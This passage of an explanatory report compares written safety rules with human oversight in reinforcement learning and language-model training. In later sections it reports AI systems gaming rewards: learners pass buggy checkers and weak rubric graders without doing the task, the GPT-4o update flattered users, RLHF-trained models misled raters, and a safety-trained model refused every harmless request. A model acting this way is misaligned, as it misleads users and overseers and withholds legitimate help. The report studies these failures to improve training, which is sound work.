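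The log also records that the program dropped two rescue goals it could no longer guarantee, so someone should read the log before accepting the new specification. The repair starts only after an assumption has failed, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

Some assumptions can't be disproved by any finite record. For example, the pump can clear high water only if the methane disappears for two steps in a row every so often. That gap might always come later, so the checker can only warn that there hasn't been one for a long time. Georgescu and colleagues also note that their method needs a finite set of states and that repairs may be slow for large specifications.

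### Shields for uncertain probabilities

Sometimes the rules are right but the probability of each outcome is unknown. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate a range for each probability and builds a shield that is safe for every value in the range.

Their shield keeps a *budget*, the highest probability of a breach allowed over the rest of the run. Before each action, the learner specifies a budget for each possible next state, which must be at least the lowest breach probability achievable from that state. The shield allows the action if the average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities in the ranges, does not exceed the current budget.

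Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads either to a safe corridor or to a ledge with an unavoidable 20% risk. If the estimated probability of reaching the ledge is between 10% and 30%, the worst case is 0.3 × 20% = 6%, and the shield blocks the action. If more data narrow the range to 15–22%, the worst case is 4.4%, and the shield allows it.

Declaring the budgets also solves the earlier problem in which a coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms. Before the toss, the robot must declare a budget for each room, for example 100% for the left and 0% for the right. The average is 50%, which is within the limit, and the shield then allows the disastrous action only in the left room.

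The method requires a finite set of safety-relevant states and data on every action in each state. Some of those actions are dangerous, so in practice the data should come from a simulator. The designer must also know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any transition can have.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, including Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. A shield built from single best estimates often earned more reward, but it frequently broke the safety limit when data were scarce. The robust shields stayed within the limit and earned more reward as the data increased. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, however, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. Even if none had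 a breach, the breach rate could be as high as 18%, so the mathematical proof is better evidence of safety than the experiment.

The proof also covers probabilities that change during a run, as long as they stay within their ranges. Collecting more data narrows these ranges, which makes the shield less restrictive, but the proof then covers only smaller changes.

Brorholt and colleagues' shield updates its estimates during training but assumes that the environment itself doesn't change. They found that even under this assumption, updating more often could do harm. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the final policies broke the safety rule in 12.9% of episodes rather than 7.0% when avoiding other aircraft, and in 9.7% rather than 4.0% when walking around a predator. Near the gravity well, frequent updates eliminated breaches, but the average reward fell from 12.9 to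 −2.3. The best update frequency seems to depend on the task.

### Shields that check for a way back

Recovery-based shields check whether the system could still return to safety. Goodall's version starts with a simple backup controller and a set of safe states that the controller can keep the system within indefinitely. For the car in the valley, these could be states where the car is nearly still at the bottom.

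Before each action, a program predicts what would happen if the learner took that action and the backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. The program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, so each predicted state is a region instead of a point. The learner may act if every region avoids the forbidden states and the last one lies within the backup controller's safe set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

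Goodall tested this on ten simulated tasks. In one, the hill-climbing car had to avoid hitting a wall on the far side of the valley. By the end of training, the shielded car scored 91.3 on average and never hit the wall. Two methods that included the safety limit in the learning objective scored 73.2 and −30.4, and breached the limit in about 12% and 0.5% of episodes, respectively.

The final shielded policies had no breaches on any of the ten tasks. However, breaches occurred early in training, when there was too little data to estimate the model's uncertainty reliably. The safety proof assumes that this stage is over. The method also needs a backup controller that can recover from a useful range of states, and the simple one used for Hopper could not.

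Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, remove the need for a ready-made backup controller by training one alongside the learner. RECREG can calculate risks from known probabilities, estimate the probabilities by counting, or learn the risks directly without a model. Only the version with known probabilities guarantees safety from the first step. The guarantee for counting requires a number of visits to every action in every state that grows as

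(H / ε)² × number of states

Here H is the number of steps within which the danger of an unsafe action must become apparent, and ε is the permitted error. With H = 20, ε = 0.01 and 100 states, this comes to 400 million visits, ignoring a constant and a logarithm. The guarantee is therefore of little use for training runs of ordinary length.

In practice, RECREG did much better than that, meeting the safety target on almost all the small simulated tasks and falling short mainly on those with more states. When the probabilities were known, it also earned more reward than ProbShield, a method that divides a risk budget among next states, on all four comparison tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to ProbShield's large set of choices, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states. Robust shields that use budgets may have the same difficulty.

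Another version of RECREG works from images. In Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A neural network learned to predict rule breaches from the screen, so the shield didn't need direct readings from the game. This version earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low breach rate, but the formal guarantee holds only if the network's predictions are accurate enough. Training still requires a correct record of when breaches occur.

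### What people can't stop in time

A shield can check every action, but a person needs time to react. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop once it starts braking. Before then, it travels another 2 metres if a program reacts in a tenth of a second, or 20 metres if a person takes one second. If an obstacle appears between 27 and 45 metres ahead, only the program can prevent the collision.

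Slowing the task down solves this problem in a simulator, but on a physical system it may change the task itself. Flipping an object in a pan, for example, can't be done in slow motion.

People also struggle when the mistake comes long before the harm. In Seaquest, a submarine at the maximum depth with 22 units of oxygen can't reach the surface in time even at the normal rate, although nothing looks wrong for many steps. An advisor who waits for visible trouble will intervene too late. So will a shield that doesn't look far enough ahead, as Brorholt and colleagues showed with their two roads, but a designer can extend its lookahead by using more computation. A person would have to learn the warning signs or do the arithmetic at every step.

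Advisors also can't always perform a task well enough to demonstrate it, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that even experienced operators can make poor corrections. Writing a rule can take less skill than performing the task. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a non-expert who watches a learner get stuck can often see why. For example, anyone can see that a jet in a game has run out of fuel, but it would take a good player to fly it for 100 million steps.

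### What long watches do to attention

The best evidence on human limits comes from research on vigilance, which began with radar operators in the Second World War. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments, starting with Norman Mackworth's first major laboratory studies in 1948. The longer people watch for brief targets, the less likely they are to detect them. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that accuracy in Mackworth's work fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, and many later experiments found the same pattern.

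The decline can start sooner. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that it usually starts within 15 minutes, and in as little as 8 minutes under demanding conditions. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites a case in which it started after 5 minutes. The person who oversaw Pong watched for four and a half hours.

A supervisor who starts blocking fewer dangerous actions may have become worse at telling dangerous from harmless, or more reluctant to block anything. Klein and Feltmate describe how researchers have separated these explanations since the early 1960s by also measuring false alarms, which here are blocks of harmless actions. Suppose a supervisor at first blocks 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of harmless ones, and an hour later blocks only 69% of the dangerous ones. Under the standard statistical model, if the supervisor has only become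 more reluctant, false alarms fall to about 7%. If the supervisor's ability to tell the actions apart has halved, with no added reluctance, false alarms rise to about 31%. An instruction to block when in doubt might fix reluctance, but it would not restore the ability to tell the actions apart, which probably requires a break or a fresh supervisor.

Supervising automation causes problems besides missed signals. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who oversee a system that rarely fails become worse at predicting its behaviour. When it does fail, they may have trouble finding the cause and choosing the right response. These problems are particularly bad with agents that improve as they learn. A person watching the careful Pong player would have waited so long for each catastrophe that they would probably have been least attentive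 when it came.

These findings come from radar displays, laboratory tasks and other automated systems, so applying them to reinforcement learning is an inference. The inference seems strong for a person who only watches a nearly finished policy. It is weaker early in training, when frequent takeovers keep the person involved.

Even an alert supervisor's standards can drift. People tend to judge an action against the learner's recent behaviour, which suits COACH but is a problem when they enforce a safety limit. If a supervisor blocks a robot arm 10 centimetres from a glass on Monday and lets it come within 5 on Friday, the limit has changed without anyone deciding to change it. A program trained on the supervisor's decisions from both days would also receive contradictory labels. A written rule stays the same until somebody edits it, and the edit leaves a record.

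### Which difficulties favour which source

The claim that people adapt and rules don't is most accurate for harms nobody has defined. For known hazards, a shield is usually better, even when the exact probabilities are unknown.

| Difficulty | Better source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A harm nobody has defined | A person, who can then write a rule | Mostly argument, plus examples from a few games |
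| A known hazard that develops too fast for people | Shield | Simple arithmetic on reaction times |
| A known hazard with unknown probabilities | Robust or recovery-based shield | Proofs under stated assumptions, and simulations |
| A change the designer can foresee | Shield that already covers the change | Two simulated tasks |
| Rare failures over many hours | Shield or trained blocker | Strong evidence on vigilance, but not from reinforcement learning |
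| A task with too many states to model | A person or a learned model | Mostly argument |

Changes that the designer didn't foresee are the hardest to judge. Specification repair handles such a change if the existing variables can describe it and the first violation does no serious harm. A person might handle a wider range of changes, but would have to notice them in time. None of these experiments tested people and a shield in the same changing environment, so how much better people adapt is unknown.

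## Human ratings and written rules in training language models

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each token is an action. A 300-word answer takes about 400 actions, and hardly any of them is harmful on its own. People therefore compare finished answers and rarely block single actions. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model.

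Written rules usually score finished answers too. Unlike a shield, a low score doesn't block an answer, so one that breaks one rule can still outscore others if it does well on everything else. Most of these rules are in plain English, so another language model has to check whether an answer follows them, and it makes mistakes. A filter that withholds finished answers is closer to a shield, but if it relies on a trained classifier, it can have gaps, as the Road Runner blocker did.

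### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method took its current form in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model then learned to score clips so that the scores predicted the choices:

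P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the gap is 3 points, it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. If the person picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps a single mistake from distorting the scores.

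Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a learner that received the true reward. On the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and in *Q\*bert* the learner never got past the first level. For one Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. These results made the method look affordable, though each task was run only once with real people.

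The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Nobody had to write a reward function or know how to steer the robot through a backflip.

The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, in tests with simulated raters, the learner did badly. The reward model had no examples of the behaviour that the learner developed later. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

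### Principles that a model applies

Comparing written answers takes longer than comparing two-second clips. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 135,296 human comparisons to train an assistant to be helpful. If each took one minute, which is only a guess, they would take about 2,250 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

To make the assistant harmless, they used no human comparisons at all. They wrote 16 principles and had a language model apply them. One principle asks which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The training went as follows:

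1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticizes its own answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. It does this four times, with a new draw each time.
3. The researchers train a second model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
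4. The second model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judging model reads them alongside a randomly drawn principle and gives the probability that each is better.
5. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these judgements and the 135,296 human ones.
6. The second model trains by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human comparisons for harm. The test was not quite fair, though, because it penalised the second model for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. Workers making the earlier comparisons were asked only to choose the more harmless answer, and evasive replies such as "I can't answer that" did well. In the final test, workers were told to prefer replies that explained the objection.

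A practical advantage of written principles is that a model can use them to relabel every pair of answers when the standard changes. Human comparisons collected before the change still reflect the old instructions.

When trained for too long, the constitutional model became harsh or added stock reassurances, such as telling users that they are valued. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they report this only as an impression.

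### Itemized rules added to a reward

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. A company with a detailed policy may want more control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore broke such a policy into small statements:

1. People write down which requests the model should refuse and how. A request for criminal advice, for instance, calls for a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, without a lecture.
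2. They split this into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" and "the answer criticizes the user".
3. A grading model estimates the probability p that each statement is true of a given answer.
4. A program multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model: total = reward model's score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ⋯
5. Another program sets the weights using model-written examples whose correct ranking follows from the policy: a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.
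6. The learner trains on the total.

Suppose the reward model, which scores only helpfulness, gives a harmful answer 3 points and any refusal 1 point. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1 for criticizing the user and −4 for harmful content, and the grading model gives each statement a probability of 0 or 1. A polite refusal gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, a refusal that criticizes the user gets 2, and the harmful answer gets −1. But a harmful answer that the reward model rated at 8 would get 4 points, more than the polite refusal. Fitting the weights on many examples makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

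Mu and colleagues compared this method with human safety ratings on the same task. Researchers on the team graded the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

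The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model trained on human ratings ranks last on this score, behind a model trained without safety data, because needless refusals and forbidden answers carry equal weight. That weighting may suit a chat assistant, but it is wrong if some answers are catastrophic. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, three automatic classifiers flagged 4–5% of the rule-trained model's answers and 0.2–1.2% of the human-rated model's.

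The first model trained on the human data also refused every harmless request in the test, for a reason that had little to do with human judgement. Only a third of the training examples for harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model had not learned that such refusals were bad. The researchers added poorly rated refusals by hand, and the table shows the corrected version. A better-planned set of ratings might have narrowed the gap further.

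### Known answers, unit tests and rubrics

For some tasks, an ordinary program can score answers without a rater or a grading model. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from *verifiable rewards*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its main uses as mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. The learner writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives 1 point to any that match the known answer or pass the tests and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the successful answers more likely.

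A common way to do this is to compare each answer's score with the average score for the same problem. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the learner gets no information from that problem, just as the car in the valley gets none until it first reaches the flag.

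*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets engineers work out what it rewards. The guide acknowledges that programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, and that learned reward models are still useful there.

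For open-ended tasks, the usual written alternative is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular request. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution as the general standard and a rubric as its application to one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on rubrics clearly beat training on a judge's overall rating. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) separates mandatory rules from graded principles. Its judge runs code to check mechanical requirements, such as a word limit, and the reward depends first on how many mandatory rules an answer meets.

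Developers also combine these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an openly available language model, describes training in which programs checked logic, code and instruction following, while models checked answers in science and mathematics. Using models to check those answers led to results 2% better on average than using a simple answer-matching program. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model trained on preferences compared each response with a fixed reference, and a judge scored research reports using a rubric.

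### One email scored both ways

Suppose a shop wants a polite email of under 100 words that explains a late delivery and gives the new date. Draft A is warm but is 140 words long and leaves out the date. Draft B is curt but complete and under the limit. A reward model scores A at 2.1 and B at 1.3, which means a predicted 69% of raters would prefer A, but the scores don't show why.

A weighted checklist gives the opposite result:

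| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a new date | 100 | No | Yes |
| Has under 100 words (checked by a program) | 75 | No | Yes |
| Explains the delay | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| Is polite | 50 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 125/300 = 0.42 | 250/300 = 0.83 |

Now a learner writes draft C, which is short and polite, explains the delay and gives an invented date. It meets every criterion and scores 1. To prevent this, someone has to add a criterion for an undesirable property, such as "the date differs from the one in the order system", with a weight of −100. In the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an answer that avoids an undesirable property gets the absolute value of its weight, here 100 points. Draft B gets (250 + 100)/400 = 0.88, draft C gets 300/400 = 0.75, and draft A gets 225/400 = 0.56.

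The checklist makes the mistake easy to find and correct, but only after somebody has noticed the false date. A rater who didn't know the real date would probably have preferred draft C too.

### The same model trained both ways

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two on a larger scale. The researchers started from one small language model and trained separate copies on rankings from checklists and from two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well answers meet stated requirements. The other two tests measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4:

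| Source of rankings | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists improved all four scores, and they did best where the requests contained explicit requirements. Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval, which has general requests. This is roughly as expected, because a checklist lists what a request requires, while a preference also reflects qualities that nobody has listed.

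The reward models sometimes gave inconsistent scores. When asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", the starting model wrote two good ones about forests. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Yet Skywork was better at predicting which of two answers people preferred, with 90% accuracy on difficult chat examples compared with 81% for checklists. A reward model's accuracy on such tests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a learner.

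The study compares forms of feedback more than it compares people with rules, because a language model wrote the checklists and judged the answers. The researchers also ranked all the answers before training, so the learner had no chance to find and exploit gaps in the scoring. The study therefore can't show which method is harder to exploit.

Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay. They suggest using rules for clear requirements ("no slang") and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes attempts to extend rubrics to creative writing and open-ended questions. One attempt trains a reward model to compare pieces of writing according to written principles, so the two approaches are becoming harder to separate.

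### What each costs to build and revise

Mu and colleagues' rules needed human labels for only 518 answers, while the human-rated version used about 23,500 ratings, four for each of 5,871 training prompts. But labelling an answer for the rules meant judging every relevant statement about it, and there were 13 to 18 of these depending on the type of request. The 518 answers therefore took roughly 7,600 yes-or-no judgements, though each is simpler than a rating from 1 to 7.

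Rules did much better than human ratings when both used the same number of labelled answers. Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on human ratings of 518 answers, and its balanced score was 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the rules. Using the full set of ratings gave a score of 85.7.

Rubrics for individual prompts can take far more work. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each, about 3,000 in all. Writing them would take 100 hours at two minutes per criterion, roughly the pace of the pathologists who wrote rules for laboratory reports. A language model can write the criteria instead, as in the checklist study, but the work then shifts to computing. In that study, judging the answers to 130,000 requests took about four days on eight high-end processors, while training took three hours.

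Written rules are quicker to correct than human ratings. Some of Mu and colleagues' raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting a preference like this can require new instructions and new ratings. With itemized rules, a researcher edits the relevant statement or the grading instructions, checks the change against the labelled answers and refits the weights. The learner has to train again in either case.

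The grading model also has to be good enough to apply the rules. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the second largest 75%. Learners trained with smaller graders refused harmless requests more often.

### Flattering the rater

A reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

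OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 1 point but raises its user rating by 2 points. If ratings make up 10% of the total, flattery lowers the total by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If they make up 40%, flattery raises it by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the company's remedies, which included stronger safeguards for honesty based on its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave.

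Raters can also reward answers that are wrong but convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on whether the answer was correct. The model trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade people even when its answers were wrong. Training on correctness made answers more accurate, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less.

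On the question-answering task, rewarding correctness gave the learner no incentive to explain its answers well, and people who read its explanations often said they were unsure whether the answer was right. On the programming task, however, people became more confident and judged the answers more accurately.

### Meeting the letter of the test

Flattery doesn't affect programs that check answers, but a learner can still pass their checks without doing the task. Suppose a learner has to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, and the tests try only 2, 7 and 9. A function that returns "yes" for 2 and 7 and "no" for everything else passes all three tests.

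Bugs in the checker have the same effect. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examines realistic bugs in programs that check mathematics, code and the commands a model sends to other software. Even simple search and learning methods found wrong answers that the checkers accepted, and used them to get high scores. The paper recommends testing a checker with many odd answers before training starts.

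*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training still works when some rewards are wrong. Whether this holds depends on the kind of error. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, a correct answer earns 0.9 points on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the learner still does best by being correct. If the checker also accepts every answer in a certain format, a wrong answer in that format always earns 1 point, so the learner does better by using the format than by solving the problem.

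Rubric graders make the second kind of error. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak grader in some runs and a strong one in others. A panel of three more capable models then checked the grades. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the learner had only just begun to satisfy, according to its grader, and measured how many of these passes all three panel members rejected:

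| Grader during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, so its accuracy on ordinary answers did little to predict what happened later. The most common error was passing an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising.

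The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the learner write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood normally rises during training as the learner learns to follow the rubric. With the weak grader, it stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

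Even a strong grader can't make up for a poor rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 9% on things it should avoid or get right. The learner wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the lopsided rubrics caused the decline. They ran each setup only once, and their judges were language models that may share blind spots with the graders. In the *Autorubric* run, which used expert-curated criteria for following instructions,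 answers became a third shorter while scores rose, so rubrics don't always lead to padding.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults, like the one for the false delivery date, but they did not test this. Such a list could never be complete, because an answer can be wrong in many more ways than there are facts it should include.

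## Planning supervision for a new task and testing it

A team that is about to train a new learner has to divide the supervision between rules and people. A sensible order of work, which combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately, is:

1. List the dangers. Separate those that people can state and sensors can observe from those that people can only recognize.
2. Enforce rules against the dangers that people can state.
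3. Give the remaining dangers to a person, with instructions on when to step in.
4. Turn recurring corrections into rules.
5. Decide before training starts what evidence would allow the person to withdraw.

### Sorting the dangers

In an invented example, a cart learns to carry boxes through a warehouse. "Stay below 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person" can be a rule if the cart's scanner detects people reliably. "Don't move a badly stacked load" is harder to turn into a rule, because a worker can see that a stack is about to slip but would struggle to define "badly stacked". Saunders and colleagues warn that hand-written programs for recognizing danger don't scale to complex settings with many kinds of accident, so a person will usually still have some supervising to do.

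The list should include only harms that justify blocking an action, not every poor choice. If the supervisor also blocked every slow detour, the cart would learn less from its own mistakes and the person would have much more to watch for.

### Telling the person when to step in

On a long task, each unsafe step can look reasonable until small errors have built up beyond correction. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, therefore recommends handing control to a person in response to explicit signals, such as high uncertainty or an unfamiliar state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight of AI agents to the risk and reversibility of each action. The cart might need approval before it enters a loading bay with a drop, live monitoring near workers, and only a daily review of its trips through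 empty aisles.

The person also needs to know when to leave the learner alone. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that correcting every minor mistake made robot arms too reliant on help. They gave their operators a written procedure:

- Complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes.
- After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until the episode times out.
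- If it does so twice in the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, where the error first began.
- After five failed episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They admit that operators can't follow this procedure strictly, and they did not compare training with and without it. It is also meant for teaching, not for preventing accidents. A robot can safely go off course only where it can do no harm, and these robots had fixed limits on where the arm could move. The cart would need similar rules before anyone let it make mistakes.

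### Turning corrections into rules

Suppose the person keeps stopping the cart from reversing around the same blind corner. The cart can measure its position and direction, so the team can write a rule, perhaps as a ripple-down exception to an existing one. If each stop takes three minutes of the person's time and the rule takes 30 minutes to write and test, the rule saves time once it has prevented more than ten stops. If the cart could injure someone at that corner, the team should write the rule after the first stop.

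Before a correction is made into a rule, someone should check that it was right, because many of the corrections Teegavarapu and colleagues studied were poor, and a rule would repeat a bad one indefinitely.

*MatHarness* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do computational materials research, divides human interventions into one-time corrections that people turn into reusable rules and oversight that recurs in every run. One of the reusable rules protects shared processors when the agent stops a running program. The same division works for hours:

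total hours after n runs = one-time hours + n × hours per run

The hours spent once on writing the rules matter less with each run, as long as the rules still fit. If the warehouse changes its layout before every run, someone has to write the rules again every time.

### The warehouse cart in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. One training run has 200,000 steps of half a second each, which makes 27.8 hours, and contains 400 dangerous moments. The team considers three plans:

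- A person watches the whole run, which takes 27.8 hours every time. Assume, generously, that this person catches all 400 dangers.
- Rules work alone. They take 8 hours to write and test once, and they catch 360 dangers per run.
- The same rules call a person for 10% of steps. This takes 8 hours once and 2.8 hours per run, and catches 395 dangers.

| Plan | Hours after 1 run | After 3 runs | After 10 runs | Dangers missed per run |
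|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full watching | 27.8 | 83.3 | 277.8 | 0 |
| Rules alone | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Rules plus a person | 10.8 | 16.3 | 35.8 | 5 |

Rules alone take the fewest hours, but the table treats a missed danger as free. Suppose instead that each one takes an hour to clear up:

| Plan | Hours after 1 run | After 3 runs | After 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full watching | 27.8 | 83.3 | 277.8 |
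| Rules alone | 48 | 128 | 408 |
| Rules plus a person | 15.8 | 31.3 | 85.8 |

Rules alone now take the most time overall, and rules plus a person take the least. The ranking is sensitive to this assumption because the person catches 35 extra dangers in 2.8 hours, or about one every five minutes. Calling a person is therefore worthwhile if a missed danger wastes more than about five minutes. Watching everything takes another 25 hours per run to catch the last five dangers, so over many runs it is worthwhile only if a missed danger wastes more than about five hours.

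If one of those five dangers could kill somebody, hours are the wrong measure. The team would have to change the rules or the task, for example by keeping people out of the area during training. Watching all of the training wouldn't be a safe alternative, because few people could stay alert for 27.8 hours, even in shifts.

The estimate of 2.8 hours per run is also too low, because it leaves out the time the person spends switching to and from other work. If the person's 20,000 steps come as 200 calls of 50 seconds each, there is a call about every eight minutes. Two minutes of switching per call would add 6.7 hours to each run. Rules plus a person would then take 102 hours over ten runs, again ignoring clear-up time. This is still far less than full watching would take.

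### Testing whether the person can withdraw

AutoSERL, Liu's system for training robots, can permanently switch off its automatic interventions after one successful episode with fewer than ten interventions. That is reasonable when interventions only speed up learning, but a person who prevents accidents should not leave after one good episode. Saunders and colleagues let the person leave once the blocker did well on labelled examples it had not been trained on. This check was enough in Pong but not in Road Runner.

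A stricter test has four steps:

1. Stop training and freeze the policy. Leave on any rules that will stay on afterwards.
2. Define a trial and a failure. For the cart, a trial could be one delivery, and a failure could be any moment when the person has to prevent harm.
3. Fix the number of trials and their conditions in advance.
4. Run the trials with the person ready to stop the cart but not helping it.

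The conditions should include things that go wrong. Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested a robot that had learned by imitation to close a bin. It succeeded in 93% of trials when the bin stayed still, but in only 7% when somebody moved the bin as the gripper approached. For the cart, the team could block an aisle or move a dummy into its path, and later have a person step out in front of it.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

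(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

A claim of under 1 failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% means a record this clean would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. It is not the probability that the cart is safe.

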